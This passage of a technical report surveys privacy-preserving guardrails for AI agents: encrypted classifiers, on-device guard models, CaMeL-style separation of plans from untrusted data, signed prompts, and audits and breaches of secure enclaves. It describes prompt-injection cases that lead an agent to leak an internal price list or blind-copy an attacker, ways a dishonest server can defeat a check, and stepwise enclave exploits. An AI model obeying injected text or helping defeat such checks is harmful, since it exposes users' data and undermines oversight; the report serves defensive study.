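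The auditor's up-to-date knowledge of attacks is therefore the only thing that can make outsourcing worthwhile. But the auditor could instead send its unsafe examples to the controller, as antivirus companies send updates to their customers' computers. The controller would then score every call locally, and nothing about the call would leave the user's side, even in encrypted form.

An auditor might refuse to share its reference examples because they are valuable or because attackers could study them. But SealCall doesn't protect them from the controller. If the controller sends the query (1, 0) in the two-number example, the scores it gets back are the first numbers of both references, and (0, 1) gives the second numbers. With real vectors of 256 numbers, 256 queries would reveal every reference. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the controller as trusted. To keep the references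 secret, the auditor would need a different protocol that returned only the verdict, and even then a user could learn something by trying many queries.

Under this business model, an auditor whose customers all sent ciphertext couldn't learn about new attacks from their traffic. It would have to get examples elsewhere, perhaps from public research or from customers who chose to report an incident.

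#### A dishonest server

SealCall's guarantees depend on the auditor's server doing the agreed calculation. The server has the public key, so it can encrypt any number. If it returned encrypted zeros for every reference, the controller would decrypt them, find no score above the threshold and release the email. Binding the verdict to the call wouldn't prevent this, because the false scores would belong to the right call.

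The controller could test the server by occasionally sending a call already known to be unsafe. The server can't distinguish an encrypted test from a real query, so a server that always returned false results would soon be caught. A server that did so rarely, or whose operator knew when an attack was due, might escape detection. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a proof that the server did the calculation correctly, but they have not built this.

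A dishonest server might also learn something about the request. It could replace the agreed score with one based on a single number in the hidden query vector, then watch whether the agent continued or stopped. Each observation would reveal a little about the vector. SealCall's confidentiality argument explicitly excludes servers that depart from the protocol. An attested enclave has an advantage here because the user's software can check which program the server is running.

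### Running a whole language model under encryption

The case for encrypted checking would be stronger if the classifier were too large to run on the user's device or too valuable to give to the user. The auditor would then supply a model that can process the task directly, which might also handle permissions better than a condensed vector does.

In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails, including Llama Guard 3 8B, entirely under CKKS. They were addressing a different problem, which is that if the main AI model runs on encrypted requests, its provider can't see when someone uses it to obtain harmful instructions. They wanted to block such requests without letting the provider read anyone's prompts.

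Their server works out an encrypted number g, which is close to 1 if the prompt is safe and close to 0 if it is harmful. It prepares the model's answer Y and a standard refusal R, also as encrypted numbers, and returns

gY + (1 − g)R + noise.

If g is 1, the user decrypts the answer, and if g is 0, the user decrypts the refusal. The server cannot determine which one it has sent. Because g is never exactly 0, the server also adds random noise. If g were 0.01, a hundredth of the forbidden answer would remain in the result, and a clever user could extract it. The noise is large enough to hide this remainder, and it becomes negligible when g is close to 1.

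The encrypted guardrails agreed with their plaintext versions on 99.7% of the prompts. They also had the same weaknesses. Llama Guard lowered the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 11.0% to 7.1%, and the other two guardrails made almost no difference. All three let through at least 98.5% of the attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages.

Min and colleagues report that the guardrails added no delay. This is true only because the guardrails run while the main model produces its encrypted answer, which takes even longer. Run separately, Llama Guard needed about 140 GiB of additional memory, filling most of a second high-end GPU. A firm that uses an ordinary, fast model would have to wait for the encrypted check to finish.

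#### How long the user would wait

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent figures. Its software automatically divides an encrypted calculation among several GPUs.

| Encrypted calculation | One H100 GPU | Eight H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, a small language model | 15.0 s | 4.94 s |
| Llama-3-8B reading 128 private tokens | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |

The second row is a fair guide to Llama Guard, which is about the same size and can return its result as soon as it has processed the prompt. But 128 tokens is only about 100 words, which might cover the employee's instruction but not the price lists and earlier emails. An agent that made 30 tool calls would wait nearly 13 minutes for its checks, even if each check fitted into 128 tokens and ran on eight dedicated GPUs.

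These times have been falling quickly. On an older GPU, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds, while an earlier system had reported 602 seconds. Results also vary widely between methods. In *MOAI* (2026), whose method of packing inputs together Min and colleagues extended, only two of the matrix multiplications in each layer of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, took 12.22 seconds per token, averaged over a batch.

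Computing on encrypted data is still far slower than ordinary computing. *Cerium* (2025) reports 8.8 seconds for encrypted BERT-Base on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, against 0.005 seconds unencrypted on one, which makes the encrypted version about 1,800 times slower with eight times the hardware. By comparison, an enclave usually adds a few per cent to a large model's running time, and sometimes perhaps a third to a small guardrail's.

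#### Splitting the request between two servers

Secure multiparty computation avoids some of this overhead by dividing the data instead of encrypting it for a single server. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), the user's device splits every number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers, so neither server can learn anything about the number from its share alone. To hide the price 14,200, the device could send 91,350 to one server and 22,850 to the other. The shares add up to 114,200, which counts as 14,200 because both servers ignore everything above the last five digits.

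Each server can add hidden numbers by adding its own shares. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires random data prepared in advance and an exchange of messages. The slowest steps involve comparisons or curved functions, which language models use in every layer. Ma and colleagues developed a general method for these steps that made BERT and GPT-style models run 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the best previous system of this type.

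That gain is useful, but the starting point was slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews cryptographic methods for running models and finds that most tests use models no larger than BERT, and that delays are still orders of magnitude longer than in plaintext. The first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters used three servers and needed about five minutes per generated token, so a classifier running on it would have taken about five minutes to answer with the single word "safe".

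The method also makes the user rely again on a promise they can't verify. The two servers can reconstruct the whole request by combining their shares, so they need to belong to organisations that won't cooperate against the user. The sales firm would have to find two such companies, pay both for every check and trust them to keep their shares apart.

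## The case for checking on the user's side or deciding without reading content

The sales employee's laptop usually holds everything a tool-intent check needs. The employee types the instruction there, the application opens the price lists there, and each proposed tool call arrives there before it runs. A check on the laptop can read all of this without giving the text to anyone new. The model provider still receives the request, but no separate inspector does. (An agent that runs in a vendor's cloud is different, because the files it opens may never pass through the laptop.)

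A system can also avoid an outside reader by basing its decisions on where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Applying these rules requires much less of the text than running a classifier does.

### Why privacy advocates prefer local processing

Much of the argument for local processing comes from a debate about AI in messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipients can read a message. In 2025 Meta announced AI features for WhatsApp that process messages on its own servers. Daniel Kahn Gillmor responded in an article for the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, that people who want AI analysis of their messages could run a model on their own device, which already has access to the messages. Gillmor accepts that this would make the app bulkier and might require better hardware, but doubts that enclaves can protect messages from the company that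 owns the machines. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, published on Gillmor's own site under the name dkg, calls local computing "the baseline step for privacy preservation".

Local processing helps only if the rest of the device is trustworthy. Gillmor cites Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, who warned that if Apple or Google built a networked AI agent into the operating system, the agent could read messages no matter what the messaging app did. A guardrail on the employee's laptop depends on the operating system in the same way.

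Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, reach a similar conclusion from the definition of end-to-end encryption. It protects a message and also any derivative of it, meaning anything calculated from its content, such as whether it contains a particular word. A server that received only a scanner's verdict would therefore already have learned something protected. Processing is "endpoint-local" in their terms if it happens entirely on the user's physical device, which rules out a private container in the cloud. They judge such processing fully compatible with end-to-end encryption and make four recommendations:

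- Companies should not use encrypted messages to train a model that other people can use.
- They should process messages on the device where possible. If they process them elsewhere, no third party may see or use the content or its derivatives, and the processing may serve only that user's requests.
- They should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses message content by default.
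- AI features should generally stay off until the user opts in.

Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, add that each feature should have its own opt-in and be easy to turn off. Knodel and colleagues approved of the Apple AI features that ran entirely on the device, but objected when Apple turned them on by default a few versions after shipping them switched off.

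Gillmor and Knodel's group were writing about assistants that summarise or draft messages, but their privacy argument applies equally to a security check, which also has to read the text. Knodel and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that most consumer devices couldn't run an AI assistant. A security check is less demanding because it only has to classify text, so it can use a much smaller model. The advice on consent is harder to apply, because a firm may not want its staff to be able to turn off a scan for leaked prices.

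### Guardrails that fit on local hardware

The best-known guard models are still too slow for an ordinary laptop. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds to respond without a graphics processor.

Smaller classifiers are much faster. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes one with 184 million parameters that runs 33 times as fast as Llama Guard 3 8B on the same gaming graphics card. Its developers trained it on passages of at most 256 tokens, so a firm would probably have to split a long price list into pieces to check it.

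*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) combines two classifiers. A simple one runs on an ordinary server processor and handles the requests it classifies with high confidence. The rest go to a model with 322 million parameters on a Huawei data-centre chip. In a live test, the simple classifier handled 123 of 130 requests on its own. This design suits a server inside the customer's own network better than a laptop.

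For phones, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, built a guardrail that checks each action of an agent operating the phone's apps.

| Guardrail | Parameters | Hardware | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Semalith v1.4* | 184 million | RTX 4090 graphics card | 11.6 ms |
| Chen, simple classifier | Under 5 million | Server processor | 38.91 ms |
| Chen, larger model | 322 million | Huawei Ascend 910C | 21.77 ms |
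| Zhang and colleagues | 1.6 to 2 billion | Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip | 4.7 s |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, for comparison | 8 billion | RTX 4090 graphics card | 387.4 ms |

The times are only roughly comparable because the phone guardrail reads screenshots and writes out its reasoning, while the faster classifiers label a short text.

Smaller models can catch nearly as many attacks as larger ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a compact guardrail that caught 88% of English prompt injections with a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds, while a model with 8 billion parameters caught 90%. But these tests mostly cover whether a text contains an attack, which is easier to decide than whether an action matches what the user wanted.

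### Following a task on a phone

Zhang and colleagues' guardrail attempts this harder judgement. Before each action, it reads the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. Three steps are often too few, so it also keeps a short running record of what the user authorised, any instructions or actions that conflict with it, and the operations the agent has completed.

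In the quotation case, the record would begin with the customer's name and the limit to public prices. Both would still be in the record when the agent proposed its email, no matter how many files it had opened. If the customer's last message contained an instruction to attach the internal cost sheet, the guardrail should record that instruction as unauthorised.

The guardrail decides separately whether an action is itself a violation and whether to block it. Attaching the cost sheet to a draft harms nobody until the agent sends the email. But nothing in the employee's request accounts for the attachment, so the guardrail may block it, and must step in by the time the agent tries to send the email. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier guardrails, which had only the label "unsafe", learned to treat innocent preparations as violations.

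They tested the 2-billion-parameter version on 210 harmful runs, each paired with a harmless one that used the same operations. It stopped 76.2% of the violations and stepped in too early 5.2% of the time. Without the special training, the same base model stopped 64.5% and stepped in too early 58.6% of the time. In a separate test with 110 tasks, the trained model cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3.

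That is a large improvement, though almost a quarter of the violations in the first test still got through. The delay would also annoy some users, because 4.7 seconds per action adds up to about two minutes and 20 seconds over 30 actions. Sending the screens to a large cloud model would not have been faster, since Gemini 3.8 Flash took 5.1 seconds.

### Limiting what an injection can do

A detector can't find an injection in text it doesn't read. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that a small detector caught 99.4% of attacks when it read the user's question together with the retrieved documents, and none when the documents were hidden.

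CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes a different approach. It restricts what injected text can affect, so it doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the files or emails. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
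2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
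5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies it.

For the quotation, the privileged model might plan to open the public price list, extract the product's price, find the customer's address in the firm's contacts and send the email. A hidden line in the customer's last message could reach only the quarantined model, which can't attach a file. If the plan used the internal list by mistake, the €14,200 would be labelled as readable only by the firm's staff. The email policy would check that label against the recipients and block the message.

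In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages, then sends a message to that address. An attacker who could post in the channel could supply a false address, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient rejects the plan. The same policy would stop a blind copy to an address the agent had found in the customer's email.

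The policy can make these decisions from the addresses and labels without interpreting the email's text. But together the two models still read the request and the files, so a provider that hosts both receives the plaintext. The firm can still run the interpreter and policies itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so it also works with models whose internals the customer can't access.

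Nikolaou and colleagues went further and checked the plan before any tool ran. They could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies this way. The other six depended on facts known only at run time, such as who currently had access to a shared file. An outside company could therefore apply many of the rules after seeing only the plan, which contains details from the employee's request but nothing from the price lists.

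### What this separation costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of prompt injections from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models, with 949 attacks on each. The researchers switched off the policies on data, so the reduction came entirely from separating the plan from untrusted text. Most of the reduction was in two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have worked.

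On a set of industrial tasks without attacks, CaMeL also lowered the agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but the newer results are less favourable, at least when several agents work together.

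All the attacks that still succeeded occurred when one agent handed work to another. In one case, the main agent kept a database's contents away from its own privileged model, but then put a summary of them in its instruction to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as trusted and sent confidential data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. No attack in the test then succeeded, but the average share of industrial tasks the agents completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points.

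Some requests don't fit the design at all. If the employee writes "do whatever the customer asks in the latest email", the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning strictly separate from data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most defences it surveyed also couldn't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads.

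#### Revoking a tool or approving an exact call

Simpler permission rules have similar drawbacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to study agents that follow a fixed plan. Under one rule, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, it loses every tool an injection could use. Dongol proved that an injection then can't reveal anything that the agent's normal work wouldn't, assuming, among other things, that each injection triggers only one tool call. For the quotation, however, the agent would lose the email tool as soon as it opened the customer's message.

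The firm could require the employee's approval instead. Dongol shows that if the employee approves sending any single email, an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send secret data before it sends the proper message. Approving the exact recipients and text prevents this, because the injected email doesn't match what the employee approved. The employee has to read the quotation before approving it, but nobody else has to read it.

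### Signed instructions and a signed history

Permission rules also need reliable information about who asked for an action. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes authenticated prompts for this purpose. Each contains its text, an identifier, a link to the prompt it came from and a policy, all covered by a digital signature.

When the agent turns the employee's request into a smaller instruction, the system signs a new prompt with a new policy. This policy allows a resource only if the earlier prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow it, and forbids a resource if any of them forbids it. The new prompt can therefore have fewer permissions than the earlier one, but never more.

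Authenticated context protects the agent's memory. After each step, the system calculates a new hash from the previous hash H<sub>n</sub>, the signature on the tool call and the result:

H<sub>n+1</sub> = SHA-256(H<sub>n</sub> ‖ signature ‖ result)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. If an attacker later inserted a false record of the employee approving internal prices, the hashes would no longer match.

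The employee's original prompt could allow the folder with public prices and forbid the internal one. Every later instruction would inherit the ban, so an injection couldn't get the cost sheet by rephrasing its request. But if the agent had to open the internal list to check that a discounted price stays above the firm's minimum, the firm would have to lift the ban. The check in the paper only compares the resource named in a call with the policy. Unlike CaMeL's labels, it doesn't trace a price from the file into an email.

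#### What the policy check still sees

The policy check needs the caller's identity and signature, the tool, the resource and the call's parameters. For an email, the parameters include the recipients and the message. A rule about recipients doesn't require reading the message, but the software that enforces the rule may still receive it. Each derived prompt also carries the full text of the employee's original request, partly so that an optional language model can judge whether the agent has drifted from it. An outside company that ran this check could learn a good deal about the quotation without opening either price list.

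Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms. This result is hard to assess because they left the full details of the evaluation for a later version. They say the biggest limitation is the difficulty of writing good policies, since the system enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one.

### Responses altered on the way

A check on the laptop can inspect only the response that arrives, which a malicious gateway may have rewritten. A good tool-intent check might still detect an email blind-copied to a stranger, but it would probably miss a lookalike software package or a changed delivery date in an otherwise correct quotation.

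Provenance rules can fail in the same way. Nikolaou and colleagues treat a value written directly into the plan as trusted, because the privileged model is supposed to have based the plan only on trusted information. If a gateway added its own address to the plan, that address would be labeled trusted. The label on the internal price would still keep that price from the attacker, but a quotation with public prices could go out with a blind copy to the gateway's address. Rajagopalan and Rao explicitly assume that the model's outputs arrive unmodified. To remove that assumption, a firm needs providers that sign their responses, or a way to verify that its gateway forwards them unchanged.

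### Users who do not want the check

Users can switch off a check that runs on their own device, so it offers little protection against an employee who intends to sell the internal price list or a customer who wants to misuse a provider's model.

A firm can run the check on its own server, where employees can't remove it. The text then stays inside the firm, but it leaves the employee's device, and the server's administrators may be able to read it. The firm's permission rules can also constrain a dishonest employee if they're enforced somewhere the employee can't change them.

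Compulsory checks on people's own devices are more controversial. In client-side scanning, software searches a person's messages or files on the device and may report what it finds. It appeals mainly because it could detect child sexual abuse material that encryption hides from the messaging service, without sending everyone's messages to a server. Knodel and colleagues note that the EU passed a temporary exception to its privacy rules to allow scanning of private communications for this material.

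Opponents object that the software makes a person's own device report on them. A government could later add other material to the search, and a false match could expose an innocent message. Even a report without the message would break end-to-end encryption as Knodel and colleagues define it, because the report is derived from the content. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, wants any exceptions to be narrow and to avoid systematic monitoring of what people write. These objections mostly concern compulsion and reporting, so they are much weaker against a check that the user chose and that reports only to the user.

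### Harm within the rules

Permission rules control where data goes without evaluating its meaning. Suppose the customer's email contains a false claim that the firm has already agreed to a 40% discount. If the plan takes the discount from that email, the quarantined model may return 40%, and the agent may apply it in a quotation that goes to the right customer and uses only public prices. The firm could refuse discounts from untrusted sources, but it has to take some details, such as the quantity, from the customer.

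Dongol gives a similar example in which Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who doesn't want a meeting writes "send your calendar" and receives the calendar. The agent has exceeded what Alice authorised, but Dongol's criterion allows this because a genuine request would have revealed the same information.

The rules are least useful against a person who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions. The chatbot can answer without calling a tool or moving confidential data, so only a check that reads the request or the answer can catch the misuse.

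## Whether the enclave can be trusted with the plaintext

A check inside an enclave replaces trust in the operator's staff with trust in the chip maker, the program in the enclave and the customer's own verification software. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that if outsiders can't audit these parts, the enclave has "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors".

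### Two audits of WhatsApp's enclaves

WhatsApp's Private Processing, the Meta service that Gillmor criticised, can summarise a user's messages on Meta's servers. It is a demanding test of enclaves because they have to keep out the company that owns the machines. The phone sends the encrypted messages through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's network address from Meta. An enclave called the Orchestrator decrypts the messages and forwards them to a second enclave, where a model writes the summary. A model called the Output Guard then checks the summary against Meta's standards in a third enclave. Cloudflare keeps a public log of the programs that may run in the enclaves.

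Meta hired two security companies to examine the system before launch. Six consultants from one of them, Trail of Bits, did most of their work in February 2025, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28, partly fixed four, and left open eight of low or informational severity.

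Trail of Bits' April 2026 article *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of the high-severity faults. Each could have let an attacker read messages while the phone accepted the attestation.

The first arose because the enclaves loaded a disk of settings from the host that the measurement didn't cover. An insider at Meta could have exploited this as follows:

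1. The insider puts a malicious program on the disk and names it like one of the public log's proofs, so that the enclave copies it.
2. A settings file on the same disk sets LD_PRELOAD, a variable that tells Linux to load a chosen file whenever it starts a program.
3. The enclave starts up and loads the malicious program with full privileges.
4. The phone asks for an attestation. The measurement is the same as an honest enclave's, so the phone sends its messages.
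5. The malicious program copies the messages out through the enclave's logs.

Meta now allows only safe characters in these settings and rejects LD_PRELOAD by name.

The second fault involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host supplies them at start-up, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs to set up each device. Hess and colleagues created a table for a nonexistent device, and the program in it wrote a value of their choice into the enclave's memory. An attacker could have used the same method to extract messages or encryption keys, again without changing the measurement. Meta fixed this with its own bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader verifies the tables' signatures, so tampering now changes the measurement.

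The third fault was in the phone's check for security updates. AMD, which makes the processors, regularly patches the firmware that signs attestations, because researchers have extracted keys from older versions. WhatsApp rejected firmware below a minimum patch level, but it read the level from the attestation, which the firmware itself writes. Compromised old firmware could report a newer patch level than it had. AMD also issues a certificate for each chip's signing key. The firmware can't forge this certificate, which includes the patch level, so the phone now checks the level against it.

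The fourth fault was that attestations contained no fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker could reuse the same attestation indefinitely. In the auditors' scenario, Meta engineers buy an ordinary AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp program on it and tamper with its memory until they extract the private key that belongs to its attestation. After extracting the key once, they can install a server inside Meta's network that keeps presenting this attestation to phones, records the messages and passes them on to the real enclave. Meta now includes a random number from the phone's connection in every attestation, so a saved copy no longer works.

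Another high-severity fault affected the sealed check. The Orchestrator didn't verify which kind of program it was connecting to, so a malicious host could have sent a request meant for the Output Guard to a summarising enclave. Both enclaves would have had valid attestations, but the check would not have run. Meta fixed this too.

#### The code that outsiders cannot rebuild

Outsiders could not reproduce Meta's enclave programs from public source code, and one developer could have changed a component without a colleague's review. Meta only partly fixed these problems. Hess and colleagues imagine a developer who alters the bootloader so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of another component's hash instead of all 32. The altered bootloader would pass every ordinary test, but the developer could find a malicious component with matching bytes in about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which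 is feasible.

Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each program comes from. That makes it harder for one employee to act alone, but outsiders still can't confirm that the program in the log matches any source code they have read.

#### What the second audit added

The other company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its review. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, postponed work on one and accepted the risk of the other four.

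One of the most serious findings was that the host could have attached extra network connections to an enclave, which could have carried private messages out. Another was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the enclave program after its vulnerabilities became known. Meta also supplied the keys that phones used to encrypt requests sent through the relay, so it could have given a particular user a malicious key. Meta addressed all three problems.

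heise's *Writing Help* adds the two audits together and gets 49 vulnerabilities. That overstates the number of separate faults, because both teams reported, for instance, that message lengths were visible and that old entries in the public log never expired.

Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust Meta not to hide anything malicious in its unpublished code, to guard its signing keys and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. This requires much less trust than relying on everyone at Meta who can reach a server, but users still depend on Meta's word even though the enclaves are supposed to keep Meta out.

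### Attacks on the chips

The auditors mostly assumed that the hardware worked. Neither team tried to attack it physically, and later in 2025 researchers published a cheap way to do so.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its motherboard slot, and must also take control of the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest enclave protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Two attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only on older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on DDR5.

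Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory in a way that makes the same data in the same place produce the same ciphertext. An attacker can record these repetitions with a device on the memory connection and use them to work out secrets, including keys. According to a passage quoted in the comments below Schneier's post, early enclaves could randomise the encryption because they protected at most 256 MB, while server chips may have to protect terabytes. The passage suggests, as a stopgap, storing a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data so that the ciphertext stops repeating. This would double the memory that the data takes up.

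A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen message because, as Gloria Z points out, whoever holds the key can produce a valid attestation for any measurement without having the chip. Hess and colleagues found that keys from earlier attacks on AMD processors were freely available online, and that AMD still issued certificates for those chips, each valid for seven years. WhatsApp didn't check which chip had signed an attestation, so an insider could have downloaded a stolen key and used it to impersonate an enclave. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log and plans to add a cryptographic proof that each machine belongs to it. Until then, the auditors consider the fault only partly fixed.

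Some attacks need no physical access. Programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small, fast memory, and one program can sometimes infer what another has just looked up. Hess and colleagues warn that this could reveal a user's text as the model splits it into tokens. A guardrail model in an enclave splits text in the same way, so it would probably have the same weakness.

Vulnerable machines don't immediately leave service when an attack is discovered. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, machines vulnerable to a 2022 attack called SGX.Fail still counted as trusted months after its disclosure.

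#### Operators who own the building

Chip makers mainly respond to attacks like TEE.fail by saying they never promised to stop them. Hess and colleagues note that AMD's design doesn't defend against advanced physical attacks such as tampering with memory while it is in use. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a Flashbots forum post that defends enclaves, makes the same point about AMD's and Intel's products. Schneier rejects this defence because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

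Each position is reasonable for a different kind of attacker. A burglar would have to get past the guards, open the right server and also take over its kernel. A company that runs its own data centre can do all of this during ordinary maintenance. Locked cages and cameras help against one rogue technician, but not against the operator who owns them. Gillmor's doubts about enclaves are therefore strongest when the operator is the attacker.

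Bakos Lang and colleagues were less worried. They judged hardware attacks improbable, provided that WhatsApp accepted only machines Meta owned, because an attacker would need physical access, custom tools, expert knowledge and perhaps luck. They wrote this before TEE.fail became public, and the tools now seem to be the easiest of these to get. Checking that Meta owns a machine excludes a chip that someone has attacked at home, but it doesn't protect against Meta attacking a server in its own building.

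The danger is smaller when the operator rents its machines. The company behind an AEGIS gateway runs its enclave in Amazon's cloud and can't insert a device into Amazon's servers, so it would need help from someone at Amazon to read the sales employee's quotation this way. A firm that fears its gateway operator more than its cloud provider therefore gains a good deal from an enclave, even one that a physical attack could defeat.

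### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

A fresh random number shows that a real enclave has just answered, but the phone may still be sending its text to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can silently redirect the connection to a compromised machine, so the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to the compromised one.

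The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection underneath it, and none prevented the attack. The weakness is rated high severity and affects WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A standards group is adding formal verification (mathematical proofs about a protocol) to its work on the successor. AEGIS ties its attestation to a TLS certificate, so its designers would need to test it against the same attack.

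The protocol established which software was running but not where, so this problem is harder to dismiss as one company's mistake than a badly checked settings file is.

### Break-ins at enclave services in November 2026

Enclave services also suffered real attacks in 2026, although these bypassed the hardware protection. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two of them.

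Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the planted-secret test. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller thinks an enclave would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An open-source developer had already reported similar cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

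At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the enclave. The company served its models with SGLang, a common program with an administrative function that can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had never set a password for this function. Its proxy should have blocked outside requests to the function, but the attacker got past it between 6 and 8 November. The enclave hardware worked as designed, but the software it protected let the attacker in.

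Volunteers had come close to preventing this. A company called teemoon had published reviews of NEAR AI's programs and pointed out the missing password in August, but it had missed the function that could run code and the fault in the proxy.

Four volunteer reviews of the code, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness at Venice, a service that resells access to these enclaves. A Venice customer's request contains the key that the enclave should use to encrypt its answer, but this key is outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request, so an insider could substitute their own key and read the answers. According to Miller, the software behind these services has had only one professional audit, in 2025, which covered a single component.

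### Whether the faults discredit enclaves

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) doubt that enclaves can keep messages private when AI features process them on a company's server. They write that end-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee against the company that runs a messaging service but has never controlled what happens to a message once it reaches a phone, and that AI features make the limits of that protection even less clear. They are less concerned when all the computing happens on the device.

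Trail of Bits had taken a more favourable view in April. It wrote that enclaves can support private AI features if developers pay rigorous attention to detail. It said the faults in WhatsApp's system, which other companies are likely to repeat, came from how Meta had built and deployed it and "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model".

The November attacks support Trail of Bits' view of the cause, since a missing password and a bypass mode are ordinary mistakes that a company can correct. But they still exposed users' requests, and similar mistakes keep occurring. The defence also doesn't cover TEE.fail, because better software at Meta wouldn't stop Meta from putting a device in its own servers. Hess and colleagues had themselves recommended tamper-evident protection for the machines because the chips alone weren't enough. EFF's doubts are therefore strongest about a company that relies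 on enclaves in its own building to keep itself from reading users' requests.

### What remains visible when the enclave holds

Even a perfect enclave sends and receives traffic that others can measure. Xie and colleagues list what the AEGIS host can still observe:

- the lengths of the request and the response, written |b| and |r|, and the sizes of the encrypted pieces that carry them;
- when each arrives, and the rhythm in which the response streams back;
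- whether the exchange finished, failed or had to start again;
- the customer's gateway key, the provider account, and the provider's name and address;
- the number of tokens used.

They call this list the leakage, L, and build it into their definition of confidentiality. An attacker picks two requests, b₀ and b₁, with the same L. The system sends one at random, and the attacker must not be able to guess which with probability noticeably better than one half. The definition gives no guarantee for two requests that differ in L.

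A host could learn a lot about the quotation from lengths alone. Encryption barely changes the length of a text, and the agent resends its whole history at every step. If the public price list has 31,000 characters and the internal one 39,000, a host that knew these lengths could tell which list the agent had opened by how much the next request grew.

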